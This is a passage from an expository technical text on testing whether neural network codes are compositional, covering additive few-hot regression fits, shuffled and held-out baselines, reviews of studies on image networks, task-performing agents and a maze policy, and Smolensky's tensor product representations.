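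Under the L1 distance, the same language gets the worst possible score, by the argument about two colours and two shapes. Testing on held-out combinations would also show that the language isn't compositional. If the blue circle is left out of the fit, its symbol never occurs in the fitting data and can't be predicted from the other blue things or the other circles.

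## Few-hot concept vectors and additive fits

Addition is the simplest composition rule in the studies so far. Andreas used it for the vectors in his Color MNIST study, and on the hand-built languages addition scored about as well as a rule with matrices. It also turns tree reconstruction error into ordinary regression, which makes the scores much easier to interpret.

### From trees to linear regression

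Write c(x) for a list with one entry per concept, where 1 means that the input x contains the concept and 0 means that it doesn't. Most entries are 0, so c(x) is a few-hot vector. The additive model is

f(x) ≈ b + Wc(x),

where f(x) is the network's code, b is a vector that all the codes share, and W is a matrix with one column per concept. Each column is a concept vector, and multiplying W by c(x) adds up the columns of the concepts present. With the concepts in the order red, blue, circle, square, a blue square is (0, 1, 0, 1), so the model predicts b plus the columns for "blue" and "square".

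TRE with addition is the same model. Addition ignores the order and grouping of a tree's primitives, so the model uses only the list c(x), not the tree's shape. If a primitive occurs twice, as in a red circle beside a red square, its entry is 2. TRE has no b, but it doesn't need one when every input has the same number of primitives, because an equal share of b can be added to each primitive's vector.

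If the error is the squared Euclidean distance, fitting W and b is linear regression. Each number in the code is an outcome with its own regression on the entries of c(x), so a code of 64 numbers needs 64 regressions with the same explanatory variables.

The term "few-hot" describes the list, which is also called "multi-hot" or "k-hot". Studies of communicating agents often use such lists as inputs. In *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication* (2019), each object is a list of 12 numbers, with one 1 among the eight numbers for colour and another among the four for shape. *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018) describes things like cats and sofas with 573 attributes, such as having a tail or wheels. Each thing has 11 of these attributes on average.

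An additive fit to the early layers of such agents is uninformative. In the second study, each agent first multiplies the list by a matrix, then applies a sigmoid, which maps every number to a value between 0 and 1. The code just before the sigmoid is exactly additive, even in an untrained network. The fit can be informative only at later layers, or in agents that see pixels.

### Four numbers

Suppose an agent's code is a single number:

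| Input | Code | Additive fit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| red circle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| red square | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| blue circle | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| blue square | 8 | 7 | 1 |

When every combination occurs equally often, the best prediction is the colour's average plus the shape's average minus the overall average. Red objects average 2, squares average 5.5 and all four objects average 3.5, so the prediction for the red square is 2 + 5.5 − 3.5 = 4. The squared errors add up to 4 and the squared distances of the codes from 3.5 add up to 29, so R² is 1 − 4/29, or 0.86.

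The fit isn't exact because changing a circle to a square adds 2 to the code of a red object and 6 to the code of a blue one. An additive model has to use the same step for both, and the best it can do is 4. The difference between the two steps is the interaction:

8 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 4.

This sum is zero for any additive code, so no choice of concept vectors can reproduce the 4. The regression spreads the 4 over the four objects, leaving an error of size 1 on each.

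### Shuffled codes and held-out combinations

An R² of 0.86 sounds high, but shuffled codes also score well on so small a grid. If we assign the four numbers to the four objects at random and fit the model again, the average R² over all 24 assignments is 2/3. For a grid of a colours and b shapes, the average is

(a + b − 2) / (ab − 1).

After we subtract their average, the ab codes can still vary in ab − 1 independent ways. Differences between colours account for a − 1 of these and differences between shapes for b − 1. Shuffling the codes spreads the variation evenly over all of them on average, so the additive model explains an average fraction (a + b − 2)/(ab − 1) of the variation by chance. The same formula holds when the codes are vectors.

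With our four numbers, R² depends only on which numbers are diagonally opposite each other in the grid. The three possible pairings score 0.86, 0.69 and 0.45, and a random shuffle is equally likely to produce each. The agent's arrangement scores 0.86, the highest possible, but so would one random arrangement in three. On a 10 × 10 grid, the shuffled average is only 18/99, or about 0.18, and a score of 0.86 would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

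Even then, beating the shuffled score shows only that the codes depend on colour or shape in some regular way, not that the two contributions add up without an interaction. Testing the model on held-out combinations is more direct. If we fit it to the red circle, the red square and the blue circle, it reproduces all three perfectly because it has three quantities to adjust. It then predicts 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 for the blue square, but the code is 8. This error of 4 is the whole interaction, whereas the error was only 1 when we fit the model to all four objects.

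This gap between the two errors shrinks as the grid grows. Leaving out one combination multiplies its error by

1 / (1 − (a + b − 1)/ab),

which is 4 for our grid and about 1.23 for a 10 × 10 grid. Holding out a single combination from a large grid is therefore hardly different from including it. A demanding test has to hold out many combinations at once, so that the model sees each colour with only a few shapes.

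### What the model takes for granted

The experimenter has to know the concepts, because the regression needs c(x). If the objects also vary in size and the list leaves size out, the effect of size ends up in the error and can also end up in another concept's vector. If most squares are large, for example, the fitted vector for "square" will include part of the effect of being large. Methods that find concepts in the codes avoid this requirement. *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (2024) shows that, in an idealised setting, the vectors for composite concepts should also be approximately sums of the vectors for their parts.

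The data also need to contain enough combinations of attributes. The study with 573 attributes uses only 463 things, so an additive model has more concept vectors than codes to fit. If the 463 attribute lists are linearly independent, the model can match any codes, including random ones. If inputs outnumber concepts, but not by much, the problem is milder, and the shuffled score will reveal it.

The model also assumes that concepts don't interact and that it doesn't matter which object has which attribute. Recording these pairings would require separate entries for the role each concept plays. *Relational Composition* (2024) warns that a search for meaningful vectors can miss such information. For example, a network might label an object with an arbitrary ID vector that refers to it without describing it.

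Nothing in the model requires the concepts to be attributes of objects. For agents that carry out tasks, they can be the tasks themselves.

### Which concept vectors the data determine

Different concept vectors can give the same predictions. In the four-number example, we can set b, red and circle to 0, blue to 3 and square to 4. We can also set b to 3.5, red to −1.5, blue to 1.5, circle to −2 and square to 2. Both versions predict 0, 4, 3 and 7. Every object has exactly one colour, so adding the same amount to every colour and subtracting it from b leaves the predictions unchanged.

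The data therefore don't determine a vector for "blue" on its own, but they determine the change from red to blue, which is 3 in both versions. When codes are vectors, the length of "blue" and its angle to "square" both depend on an arbitrary choice. The usual remedy is to make the colour vectors sum to zero, and likewise the shape vectors. An attribute that is either present or absent, such as having a tail, doesn't have this problem if it varies independently of the others, because its vector is the difference its presence makes to the code.

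Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, ask how many combinations one needs. They prove that if a code is exactly additive, two combinations per value can be enough to predict all the others. For three colours and three shapes, suppose we have codes for the red circle, red square, blue square, blue star, green star and green circle. We have never seen a red star, but we can start from the red square and add the step from square to star, which we know from the blue objects:

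red star = red square + blue star − blue square.

In general, predicting a combination requires a chain of observed combinations that connects its colour with its shape. Two combinations per value don't guarantee such a chain. If red and blue occur only with circles and squares, and green and yellow only with stars and triangles, each value appears in two combinations, but we can't predict the red star because no chain connects red with stars. Uselis and colleagues avoid this by arranging their combinations in a cycle, like the six above.

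(Their proof has a small slip. With n colours and n shapes, it says that the 2n observed combinations determine all 2n concept vectors. In fact one can still add a vector to every colour and subtract it from every shape. Requiring each family to sum to zero, which they prove separately for the vectors they define, removes the ambiguity. The predictions for new combinations are the same either way.)

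If red objects are always circles and blue objects always squares, the data determine only the combined step from red circle to blue square. When the correlation is strong but not perfect, regression can still separate the two concepts, but simple averages can't. For example, suppose the codes are exactly additive, with 0 for a red circle, 4 for a red square, 3 for a blue circle and 7 for a blue square. In a dataset of nine red circles, one red square, one blue circle and nine blue squares, the blue objects average 6.6 and the red ones 0.4. Shape accounts for 3.2 of the 6.2 difference. Regression recovers the correct color step of 3.

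When there is also an interaction, R² and the concept vectors can depend on how common each object is. If we use the original codes 1, 3, 2 and 8 with the same nine-to-one mixture, R² rises from 0.86 to 0.97, even though the agent's code hasn't changed, because the mixture contains fewer of the objects that the model gets most wrong. If there are ten of each object except the blue square, of which there is one, the fitted step from red to blue is 1.6 instead of 3. Colour has no single effect when there is an interaction, so the fitted step is an average that depends on which objects are common. Anyone who compares concept vectors or R² values between two datasets should first give every combination the same weight.

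### Real attributes against random ones

Sylvain and colleagues applied the additive model to photographs, where the experimenter can't supply every combination of attributes. They found that a lower ratio of TRE with real attributes to TRE with random ones correlated with higher accuracy on new categories, most strongly for birds, but this correlation is hard to interpret.

Attributes are assigned to each category, so every photograph of a species has the same few-hot list. The bird dataset has 312 attributes and only 150 training species. If the species' lists are linearly independent, the additive model can fit any vector for each training species, whether or not the encoder builds its codes from wing colours and beak shapes. The error on those species then measures how closely the photographs of each species cluster together. Such clustering would plausibly help an encoder recognise new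 species even if its code isn't compositional.

The random attributes may or may not correct for this, depending on how Sylvain and colleagues assigned them. The paper describes them only as a random binary matrix. If each species had its own random list, a model using the random attributes could also fit any vector for each species, and the comparison would be fair. If each photograph had its own list, any encoder that clusters photographs by species would get a low ratio. Sylvain and colleagues fitted the concept vectors on a training split but defined the score over the whole dataset, so the species used in the fit may dominate the average. An error computed only on new species would be much easier to interpret, because the model can't have memorised their vectors.

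The correlation also depends heavily on the encoders trained to reconstruct images. These have ratios around 1 and recognise new bird species in about 9–15% of photographs, while the others have lower ratios and recognise them in roughly 24–40%. Without the reconstruction-based encoders, the correlation for birds weakens from −0.90 to between −0.1 and −0.5, depending on the size of the encoder and on which variant of one training method the published ratios refer to.

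Sylvain and colleagues also trained versions of the encoders with the added task of predicting the attributes from small patches of the photograph. Among the smaller encoders, this raised accuracy on new bird species for every training method. But the ratio improved, meaning it fell, for only four of the seven methods in their table, and it rose for the other three. With Deep InfoMax, a method that trains without labels, accuracy rose from 24% to 33% while the ratio rose from 0.77 to 0.88. So the ratio separates good types of encoder from bad ones, but it doesn't reliably track improvements within a type.

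### Image networks trained on more combinations

Uselis and colleagues (2025) used a grid of generated images to control which combinations of attributes a network was trained on. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, to identify two attributes of each picture, such as a digit and its colour. Each attribute had n possible values, and each value appeared in training with k values of the other attribute. They then tested the network on the remaining combinations.

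With three values and two partners each, the network was nearly perfect on familiar combinations, but for digits its accuracy fell by about 78% on new combinations. Accuracy on new combinations rose with either more partners or more values.

More pictures of the same combinations didn't close the gap. But in the main version of this experiment, each value was paired with only one other. If every red object is a circle and every circle is red, the network can't learn from the labels which feature is the colour, however many pictures it is trained on. The better evidence comes from a dataset of photographs in the appendix, where each value was paired with two others and extra pictures still didn't help.

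Uselis and colleagues then fitted the additive model to the networks' codes, using 100 pictures of every combination, including those absent from training. They describe three phases:

| Share of combinations in training | What they found |
|---|---|
| Under 10% | A classifier recovers the attributes less than 80% of the time, and the network is at chance on new combinations |
| 25–75% | A classifier recovers the attributes perfectly, and accuracy on new combinations is 60–80% |
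| Over 75% | R² is above 0.8, and accuracy on new combinations is above 90% for most datasets |

The middle row is an example of a code that is readable but not additive. The R² in the last row is far above the 0.18 that shuffling would give with ten values of each attribute. The accuracies may be slightly inflated, because Uselis and colleagues deliberately used the test set to choose when to stop training, to give the networks the best possible chance.

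R² could have risen because the interaction shrank or because the network stopped encoding position. Their formula measures the error on every picture, so it also counts differences between pictures of the same combination, such as where the object is. Averaging the codes for each combination before the fit would separate the two explanations, as it would in Andreas's Color MNIST study. The experiment also can't show that additive codes cause the better accuracy, because training on more combinations could produce both.

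Uselis and colleagues tested held-out combinations in large networks trained on ordinary images, using CLIP, which matches images with captions, and several other networks. They estimated concept vectors for each network from two combinations per value, then used them to classify pictures of new combinations. The definition of an additive code in this work comes from research on CLIP, where *Compositional Structures in Vision-Language Models* used sums and differences of vectors for tasks such as classification and retrieval.

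This would work perfectly for an exactly additive code with independent concept vectors. No network was perfect, but in every dataset the best one exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one of the two attributes. CLIP did best on colour, and DINOv2, which learns from images without captions or labels, did best on shape, scale and orientation. Accuracy is a lenient measure here, since a prediction can be some distance from the real code and still be closest to the right label.

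They also trained classifiers directly on the codes for one dataset of abstract shapes. As the share of combinations used for training rose from 25% to 93%, a linear classifier on DINOv2's codes improved from 68% to 86%, and a small neural network from 70% to 95%. Some of the information about the attributes is evidently encoded nonlinearly, so a linear classifier can't recover it.

### What a network can learn from an additive code

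An additive code might still be of little use to the part of the network that acts on it. *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2025) works out which tasks a model can generalise on when it starts from such a code. The theory covers kernel models, which keep the code fixed and learn only how to weight its entries. Very wide neural networks behave approximately like kernel models.

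The simplest case is a weighted sum of a few-hot vector, which gives each concept a value and adds up the values of the concepts present. Such a sum can't represent whether two items belong to the same group, for the same reason that addition couldn't fit the "exclusive or" language. So if a network correctly classifies whether two items match and its last step is a weighted sum, the representation before that step must contain an interaction between concepts, and we should expect an additive model to fit it poorly.

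Lippl and Stachenfeld therefore also let the few-hot vector pass through a network with random weights, which adds parts that respond to particular combinations, such as "blue and square". For two components, the model's answer on a training example becomes

f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂).

The last term, f₁₂, lets the model learn any answer for any pair in training. But training never sets f₁₂ for a new pair, so only the first two terms remain. The model can therefore memorise every training answer in a same-or-different task and still fail on new pairs.

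With more components, the model can also use any partial combination that occurred in training, which Lippl and Stachenfeld call conjunction-wise additivity. In one of their tasks, a context signal determines which of two features decides the answer. The two features may form a new pair at test time, but each feature's pairing with the context is familiar from training. One term can supply the answer when the context selects the first feature and be zero otherwise, and another can do the same for the second feature. The task is therefore solvable in principle, although no sum of separate concept values can solve it.

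In practice, the model may not find the solution. One problem is what they call a memorization leak. Consider a task in which the model has to add two numbers between −4 and 4 that it sees only as labels, and suppose that it trains only on pairs that include a 0. If the code devotes a weight of 0.4 to each number separately and 0.2 to the pair, the model learns the answer for (3, 0) by dividing the credit between "3" and the pair "3 and 0" in the ratio 0.4 to 0.2. For the new pair (3, 3), the credit that went to the pairs is lost, and the model answers 4 instead of 6. In general, its answers on new pairs shrink by the factor

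m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S),

where S is the weight of each separate number and p is how many numbers play the part of the 0. With p = 1 and S = 0.4, m is 2/3. With p = 4 it rises to 0.89, and for a plain few-hot code, where S is 0.5, it is always 1.

An additive fit can have a high R² even when the code contains a small interaction. A model that learns from that code will rely on the interaction to some extent, and the resulting errors appear only on new combinations.

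The other problem is that a model can learn a shortcut. In the hardest version of the context task, Lippl and Stachenfeld hold out every case in which the first feature points to category 2 and the second to category 1. Relying on the context alone gives the right answer in two thirds of the remaining cases but in none of the held-out ones. A kernel model either learned the rule and got every held-out case right or followed the context and got every one wrong, depending on how strongly the code represents pairs compared with single components.

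Lippl and Stachenfeld tested the theory on three kinds of deep network, which saw pairs or triples of handwritten digits or small photographs. On addition, the networks' answers for new pairs were again too small by a roughly constant factor. More varied training pairs reduced the problem, as did placing the two images further apart. In the networks trained on digits, the greater distance also made the internal code less specific to pairs, as the theory requires. On the hardest context task, all three kinds of network did worse than chance. The theory matches the pattern of errors but doesn't predict how large they will be in a deep network.

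The limits apply to models whose code stays fixed. In an earlier version of the paper (2024), Lippl and Stachenfeld report that networks that change their internal codes during training can generalise on a same-or-different task. A network could do this by giving all the items in a group the same code, so that a new pair looks like a familiar one.

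## Agents that carry out tasks

An agent that carries out tasks has to represent what it should do as well as what it sees. If its tasks share components, such as "remember the stimulus" or "respond in the opposite direction", these can serve as the concepts in an additive model, where the agent's representation of a task is the sum of the contributions of the task's components. Researchers can test this model by decoding the components from the agent's activity, reconstructing the activity from the components, or intervening on a component and observing what the agent does.

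### Twenty tasks in one network

Neuroscientists trained a recurrent network of 256 units on 20 tasks, most of them taken from experiments on animals. In the Go task, the network sees a stimulus on a circle and responds in its direction. In the Anti task, it responds in the opposite direction. Delayed Go and Delayed Anti follow the same rules, but the stimulus disappears and the network has to remember it until a signal to respond. Each task has its own input unit, called a rule input, which is switched on to indicate the task. These inputs don't indicate that Delayed Go has anything in common with Go.

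To get one vector per task, the researchers averaged the network's activity over all stimuli at the end of the stimulus period. They then compared Delayed Go − Go with Delayed Anti − Anti. In an additive code, both differences equal the contribution of "delayed", so this combination is zero:

Delayed Anti − Anti − Delayed Go + Go.

This is the same interaction as in the grid of colours and shapes. The two differences looked very similar in plots from 20 networks. A second set of four tasks, in which the network has to ignore one of two inputs, gave a similar result in 40 networks.

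However, the plots could hide a large interaction. Four task vectors can vary in three independent ways, which here are the effect of "anti", the effect of "delayed" and the interaction. The researchers plotted only the two directions with the most variation. Suppose the three effects are at right angles, with sizes of 10 for "anti", 10 for "delayed" and 9 for the interaction. The plot would then show a perfect square, even though the interaction accounts for 29% of the variation. An additive fit would have an R² of 0.71, barely above the average of 0.67 for shuffled codes on a two-by-two grid. Finding the same square repeatedly across networks is good evidence that the interaction is smaller than the other two effects, but it could still be nearly as large as they are.

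### Running a task from other tasks' inputs

The researchers also changed the rule inputs. They left the Delayed Anti unit off, set Anti and Delayed Go to 1, and set Go to −1. The network then performed Delayed Anti well. It failed when they turned on only Anti, or Anti and Delayed Go without setting Go to −1.

Each rule input reaches the recurrent units through a fixed list of weights, w. The combined instruction therefore delivers

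w(Anti) + w(Delayed Go) − w(Go),

which differs from w(Delayed Anti) only by the interaction among the four lists. If the interaction is zero, the network receives exactly the same input as usual. The experiment tests whether it is small enough not to disrupt the task. Unlike the plots, this test leaves out none of the dimensions.

The method failed for a group of matching tasks, in which the network sees two stimuli and responds either only if they match or only if they don't. Depending on the task, two stimuli match if they have the same direction or if they lie in the same half of the circle. Combining the other three rule inputs didn't make the network perform the task of responding only to identical directions. The network had therefore learned only some of the relationships between its tasks in an additive form.

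These networks had already practised Delayed Anti with its own rule input, so their success shows that other inputs can trigger a familiar skill. In a related experiment, networks trained only on Go, Delayed Go and Anti could learn Delayed Anti by changing only the weights from the rule inputs. This suggests that the rest of the network already had what the task needed, although the new weights came from further training rather than addition.

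These networks also developed about 15 clusters of units, each active mainly in certain tasks, and silencing one group of units could disable one task and leave others intact. This clustering is separate from additivity, because rotating the activity so that every unit becomes a mixture of all the old ones would destroy the clusters but preserve every additive relation between representations.

Shared dimensions don't establish additivity either, because two tasks can use the same dimensions without having any component in common. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* analyses 20 networks trained on five decision tasks. Activity in four of the tasks lies in largely overlapping subspaces, while activity in the fifth, which relies on working memory, lies in a nearly separate one.

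### Following written instructions

A stricter test uses tasks that the network has never practised. In *Natural language instructions induce compositional generalization in networks of neurons*, Riveland and Pouget (2024) trained recurrent networks on 45 of 50 related tasks and tested them on the other five. Most networks received a written instruction that a language model had converted into a vector. The language model stayed fixed during training, and a trainable linear layer reduced its output to 64 numbers.

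Two kinds of network received no language. One had an unrelated vector for each task. The other had ten vectors for components of tasks, such as choosing the stronger or the weaker stimulus, and received a combination of them, much like a few-hot list. These are the average scores on the first attempt at a new task:

| Source of the task information | Correct |
|---|---|
| Unrelated vector for each task | 39% |
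| GPT-2 | 57% |
| Word counts | 64% |
| GPT-2, extra large | 68% |
| CLIP's text encoder | 68% |
| SBERT | 79% |
| SBERT, large | 83% |
| Hand-coded components | 88% |

The 39% reflects behavior that helps in every task, such as waiting for the signal to respond. SBERT did best among the language models, probably because its training included judging the logical relationship between sentences. Model size mattered less, and the standard GPT-2 did worse than counting words. Even with a perfect description of the components, the network was still wrong 12% of the time, so the language model can't explain all the errors.

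Training on tasks closely related to a new task seems to be important for performing it well. When Riveland and Pouget held out four to six tasks from the same family, the score fell from 88% to 72% with hand-coded components and from 83% to 71% with the large SBERT network.

They also combined the vectors of related tasks, as in the 20-task experiment, but this time to represent a new task. For example, they could start with "choose the stronger stimulus in channel 1" and add the change from "stronger" to "weaker" in channel 2 to get "choose the weaker stimulus in channel 1". This raised the score of the networks with unrelated vectors from 39% to 60%. Networks with language did far better when they received instruction vectors combined in the same way.

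### Shared components in the activity

Riveland and Pouget looked for the same structure in their networks' activity. When the channel-1 version of "choose the weaker stimulus" was held out, the change from "stronger" to "weaker" still pointed in a consistent direction in the hand-coded network (92% on that task) and the large SBERT network (82%). The extra-large GPT-2 network had no clear direction for this change and scored 6%.

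To measure this, they trained linear decoders on one set of tasks, such as "stronger" versus "weaker" in channel 2, and tested them on the matching tasks in channel 1. The decoders' accuracy correlated with performance on new tasks (r = 0.61). The reported p-value matches about 450 data points, as expected from nine types of network and 50 tasks, so the correlation may partly reflect that better language models improve both scores. Correlations within each type of network would be more convincing.

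A decoder that transfers to another setting is also weaker evidence than an additive fit. Suppose the codes for "stronger" and "weaker" are 0 and 2 in channel 2, and 0 and 10 in channel 1. A boundary at 1 classifies all four correctly, but the codes are not additive, because the interaction is 10 − 2 = 8.

Some of the most important units aren't additive at all. In the large SBERT network, one unit's preferred direction turned by 180° between the ordinary and "anti" versions of Go, even though the "anti" version was new. In simplified form, its activity is 1 + cos θ in Go and 1 − cos θ in Anti, where θ is the stimulus direction. Averaged over all directions, the activity is 1 in both tasks, so the unit contributes nothing to the difference between their average vectors. A model that adds a task contribution to a direction contribution predicts 1 everywhere and explains none of the unit's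 variation.

The same applies to the averages in the 20-task experiment. They can show that a network labels its tasks additively, but they can't show the reversal itself, which is an interaction between task and stimulus.

### Describing a task to a partner

Riveland and Pouget also had one network describe a task to another. The first network received example trials and feedback on its responses, but no instruction. Its weights stayed fixed while a search adjusted its 64-number task vector until the network performed well. Another part of the first network, which had learned to turn activity into instructions, then produced a description of the task for the second network.

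| Tasks held out from the first network | Partner trained on all tasks | Partner new to the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 78% |
| Held out when it learned to act | 82% | 73% |
| Held out when it learned to act and to write | 71% | 63% |

With no tasks held out, 53% of the descriptions were sentences that the writing part had never seen in training. A partner trained on all tasks scored 88% with these, but only 31% when given the first network's task vector directly. The two networks had the same design but different weights, so the same 64 numbers represented different things in each. Concept vectors fitted to one agent will generally have the same problem when copied into another.

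Both agents learned from instructions that people wrote, whereas the agents in reference games had to invent a language. Their success therefore shows that they could use an existing compositional language on new tasks.

### Adding and subtracting goals in a maze

In a 2023 post, Alex Turner described intervening inside an agent while it was acting. The agent was a simulated mouse in a maze, controlled by a network with 3.5 million parameters. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right part of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse might head for the cheese or for the top-right corner.

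Turner ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, with the mouse at the start. The "cheese vector" is the difference between the two sets of activations about halfway through the network, a list of 32,768 numbers. He made the "top-right vector" the same way, by comparing a maze with a path to the extreme top-right corner to the original maze.

Subtracting the cheese vector is a real test only after the mouse leaves the starting square, because at that square arithmetic guarantees that the result is the activity without cheese. If a is the normal activity at some other square and c is the cheese vector, a − c equals the activity without cheese only if the cheese contributes the same amount wherever the mouse is. Subtracting c often made the mouse nearly ignore the cheese, so any interaction between the mouse's position and the cheese's contribution was usually too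 small to matter. The method also worked on the other agents of this type that ever went out of their way for cheese, though less clearly on one of them.

Adding the top-right vector, t, often drew the mouse to the top-right corner. Using a − c + t combined the two effects, which Turner describes as roughly additive. He shows plots of the mouse's preferred moves in selected mazes but gives no success rates, so we can't tell how often the combination works.

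The failures are also informative:

- Adding the cheese vector didn't make this mouse seek cheese more, although it did in a test of a similar agent.
- Subtracting the top-right vector had little effect.
- Large multiples of the top-right vector eventually produced nonsensical moves.
- The top-right vector usually had less effect in small mazes, and vectors from small mazes could cause strange routes in large ones.

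Reversing the sign of these vectors does not reverse their effect, as it would if behaviour depended on them linearly. Turner had no explanation for this. The later layers may limit how strong or weak each attraction can become.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) also concludes that the cheese vector reflects the cheese's location and not the walls, because a vector from one maze worked in another with the cheese in the same place. An additive model of this agent would therefore need a separate concept for cheese at each location. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* reports somewhat similar evidence from an agent with several targets, in which strongly negative activations mark regions of interest and become much more positive as the agent collects things.

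It is less clear what the top-right vector represents. The paper suggests that it raises the priority of reaching the corner. A reader of Turner's post suggested instead that it makes the network represent a path that isn't there. Either effect would send the mouse to the top right.

The maze experiments don't show that the network itself builds its activity by addition, because Turner added the vectors. Testing whether a sum of vectors reconstructs the network's own activity would take one more picture of the starting position, with a path to the corner and no cheese. If the code is additive, the activity for that picture should equal a − c + t, where a is the starting activity in the original maze with cheese. Any difference between the two is the interaction.

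### Colour and shape instructions

In *Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Reinforcement*, Lin, Azaman and colleagues (2023) trained agents to find objects such as a "red sphere" in a virtual room. The agents trained on 20 of the 25 possible combinations of five colours and five shapes. Three agents reached the target reward on these combinations after an average of about 67,000 episodes, and on the five held-out combinations after about 95,000.

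Other agents first learned to follow single words, such as "red" or "sphere". They then needed 600 more episodes to learn the familiar combinations and 5,500 to learn the held-out ones. Lin and colleagues describe this as a 100-fold and a 20-fold speed-up, but the first stage had taken 168,000 episodes, so the total was higher than for agents trained only on combinations. The benefit was clearer on new instructions with one colour and two shapes, such as "red sphere cylinder". On the least familiar of these, the agents trained in both stages earned an average reward of 5.6. Agents trained only on combinations earned −5.1, or −23.2 when trained for as long as both stages together.

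To explain the difference, Lin and colleagues counted principal components, which are the directions in which activity varies most. They averaged each agent's memory activity for 50 three-word instructions. Three components accounted for 90% of the variation in agents that had skipped the single words, compared with seven in agents that had learned them. Lin and colleagues suggest that the larger space may help the agents represent more complex combinations.

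The number of components doesn't show whether the code is additive. The 50 instructions pair five colours with ten pairs of shapes. An additive code could have at most eight independent directions, four for colours and four for shapes, so seven components are consistent with additivity. But three would be too, and a code with large interactions could also have seven. The code in the earlier red and blue example was a single number and still wasn't additive.

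Fitting a model to the same 50 averages would give much better evidence without further data. For shuffled codes, the average R² would be 8/49, or about 0.16. A much higher R² for the agents with both stages, especially on held-out instructions, would support the explanation. The success of Lin and colleagues' agents on new combinations is good evidence of what the agents can do, but it doesn't show how they represent the instructions.

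### Tasks built from modules

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, define the components of a task mathematically. A task is a k-hot vector z that selects a few modules from a larger set. In their main experiments, the selected entries have values from 0.5 to 1, so a module can also contribute more or less strongly. Each module is a weight matrix Θₖ, and the correct answer for an input x is

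y = Ω ReLU(Σ zₖΘₖx),

where Ω is a matrix that all the tasks share. The modules' weights add up, but their outputs generally don't. If two modules give 3 and −2 before the ReLU, their separate outputs are 3 and 0, while the two together give 1. A network that only added up the answers it had learned for single modules would be wrong.

They trained ordinary feed-forward networks that receive x and a description of z, then tested them on held-out combinations. Performance improved with more training tasks and with larger networks. Redhardt and colleagues also tried several ways of describing the task. These are the R² values for tasks with up to three of 16 modules:

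| Description of the task | Decoding z from the description | Decoding z from the third layer | Performance on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| z itself | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Written instruction | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| z passed through an invertible network | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Examples of the task | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

A linear decoder predicting z from the examples did worse than always guessing the average, which is why its R² is negative. But a linear decoder could recover most of z from the network's third layer, so the network had converted the description into a form that a linear decoder can use. Networks also tended to do better on new tasks when z was easier to decode from them. Even when a network received z directly, z became hard to decode from the deeper layers if the network failed to generalize.

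These results measure what can be decoded from the activity. As with the readable code for red and blue shapes at the start, the activity need not be a sum of separate contributions. Redhardt and colleagues could test whether it is a sum by averaging the third layer's activity over x and fitting the result from z. They could then edit the activity to replace one module with another, which would show whether the network uses the decoded information.

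The results were similar in a second family of tasks, where a network learns to act in a grid world with rewards made from several components. In the main experiments, networks did worse if some modules appeared in training only with one another, which is the same problem as having no chain of observed combinations between red and stars. Networks also did worse when some modules were rare, but not when a few were especially common.

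For a network to generalize to a new task, the task's description must preserve the information about its components and also relate it to familiar tasks in a way that the network can learn from its training tasks. Riveland and Pouget gave some networks an unrelated vector for each task. The vectors identified every task uniquely, but these networks scored only 39% on new tasks. A new task's vector had never appeared in training, so the network had no way to learn which components it stood for. Redhardt and colleagues' conclusion that any description that preserves information about a task's components is enough for generalization, and that language has no special role, is therefore too strong.

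## Fitting roles and fillers to sequence networks

An additive model with one vector per word predicts the same code for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" because addition ignores order. Treating "cats as subject" and "cats as object" as two unrelated concepts would distinguish the two sentences, but the model would no longer represent that both concepts involve cats.

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a way to keep both pieces of information. He called the items in a structure "fillers" and the positions or functions they can have "roles". In "cats chase dogs", "cats" fills the subject role and "dogs" fills the object role. Each filler and each role has its own vector, and multiplication binds each filler's vector to the vector for its role.

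### Binding by multiplication

The tensor product representation of a structure is

T = Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ,

where fᵢ is the vector of a filler and rᵢ is the vector of its role. The symbol ⊗ stands for the outer product, a table in which each number of the filler vector is multiplied by each number of the role vector.

Suppose A is (1, 2), B is (3, 1), the role "first" is (1, 1) and the role "second" is (1, −1). Each outer product then has two rows, which appear one after the other in the table below.

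| Sequence | Item in first position | Item in second position | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A then B | (1, 1), (2, 2) | (3, −3), (1, −1) | (4, −2), (3, 1) |
| B then A | (3, 3), (1, 1) | (1, −1), (2, −2) | (4, 2), (3, −1) |

The first column of both sums is (4, 3), which is A + B. The second column is A − B for one sequence and B − A for the other, so it depends on their order.

We can also recover the first item from each sum. Taking the dot product of each row of the first sum with (½, ½) gives (1, 2), which is A. Doing the same with the other sum gives (3, 1), which is B. This works because (½, ½) has a dot product of 1 with "first" and 0 with "second". Such a vector exists for every role if the role vectors are linearly independent. If all the roles have the same vector, the order disappears and we are back to a plain sum.

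### Fitting the model and replacing the encoder

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, tested whether ordinary recurrent networks produce codes like this even though nothing in their design requires it. Their model writes the table T as one long list and multiplies it by a matrix M:

f̂(x) = M · flatten(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ).

The experimenter decides which role each item has. Gradient descent then fits the filler vectors, the role vectors and M to bring the model's codes as close as possible to the network's. The model multiplies each filler vector by a matrix specific to its role, much as Andreas's rule for messages multiplies the first and second parts by different matrices.

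McCoy and colleagues compared six ways of assigning roles. For the digit 6 in the sequence 3, 1, 1, 6, they are:

| Role scheme | Role of the 6 |
|---|---|
| Left-to-right | fourth |
| Right-to-left | last |
| Bidirectional | fourth and last |
| Wickelroles | between a 1 and the end |
| Tree | right branch of the right branch |
| Bag-of-words | the same as every other digit |

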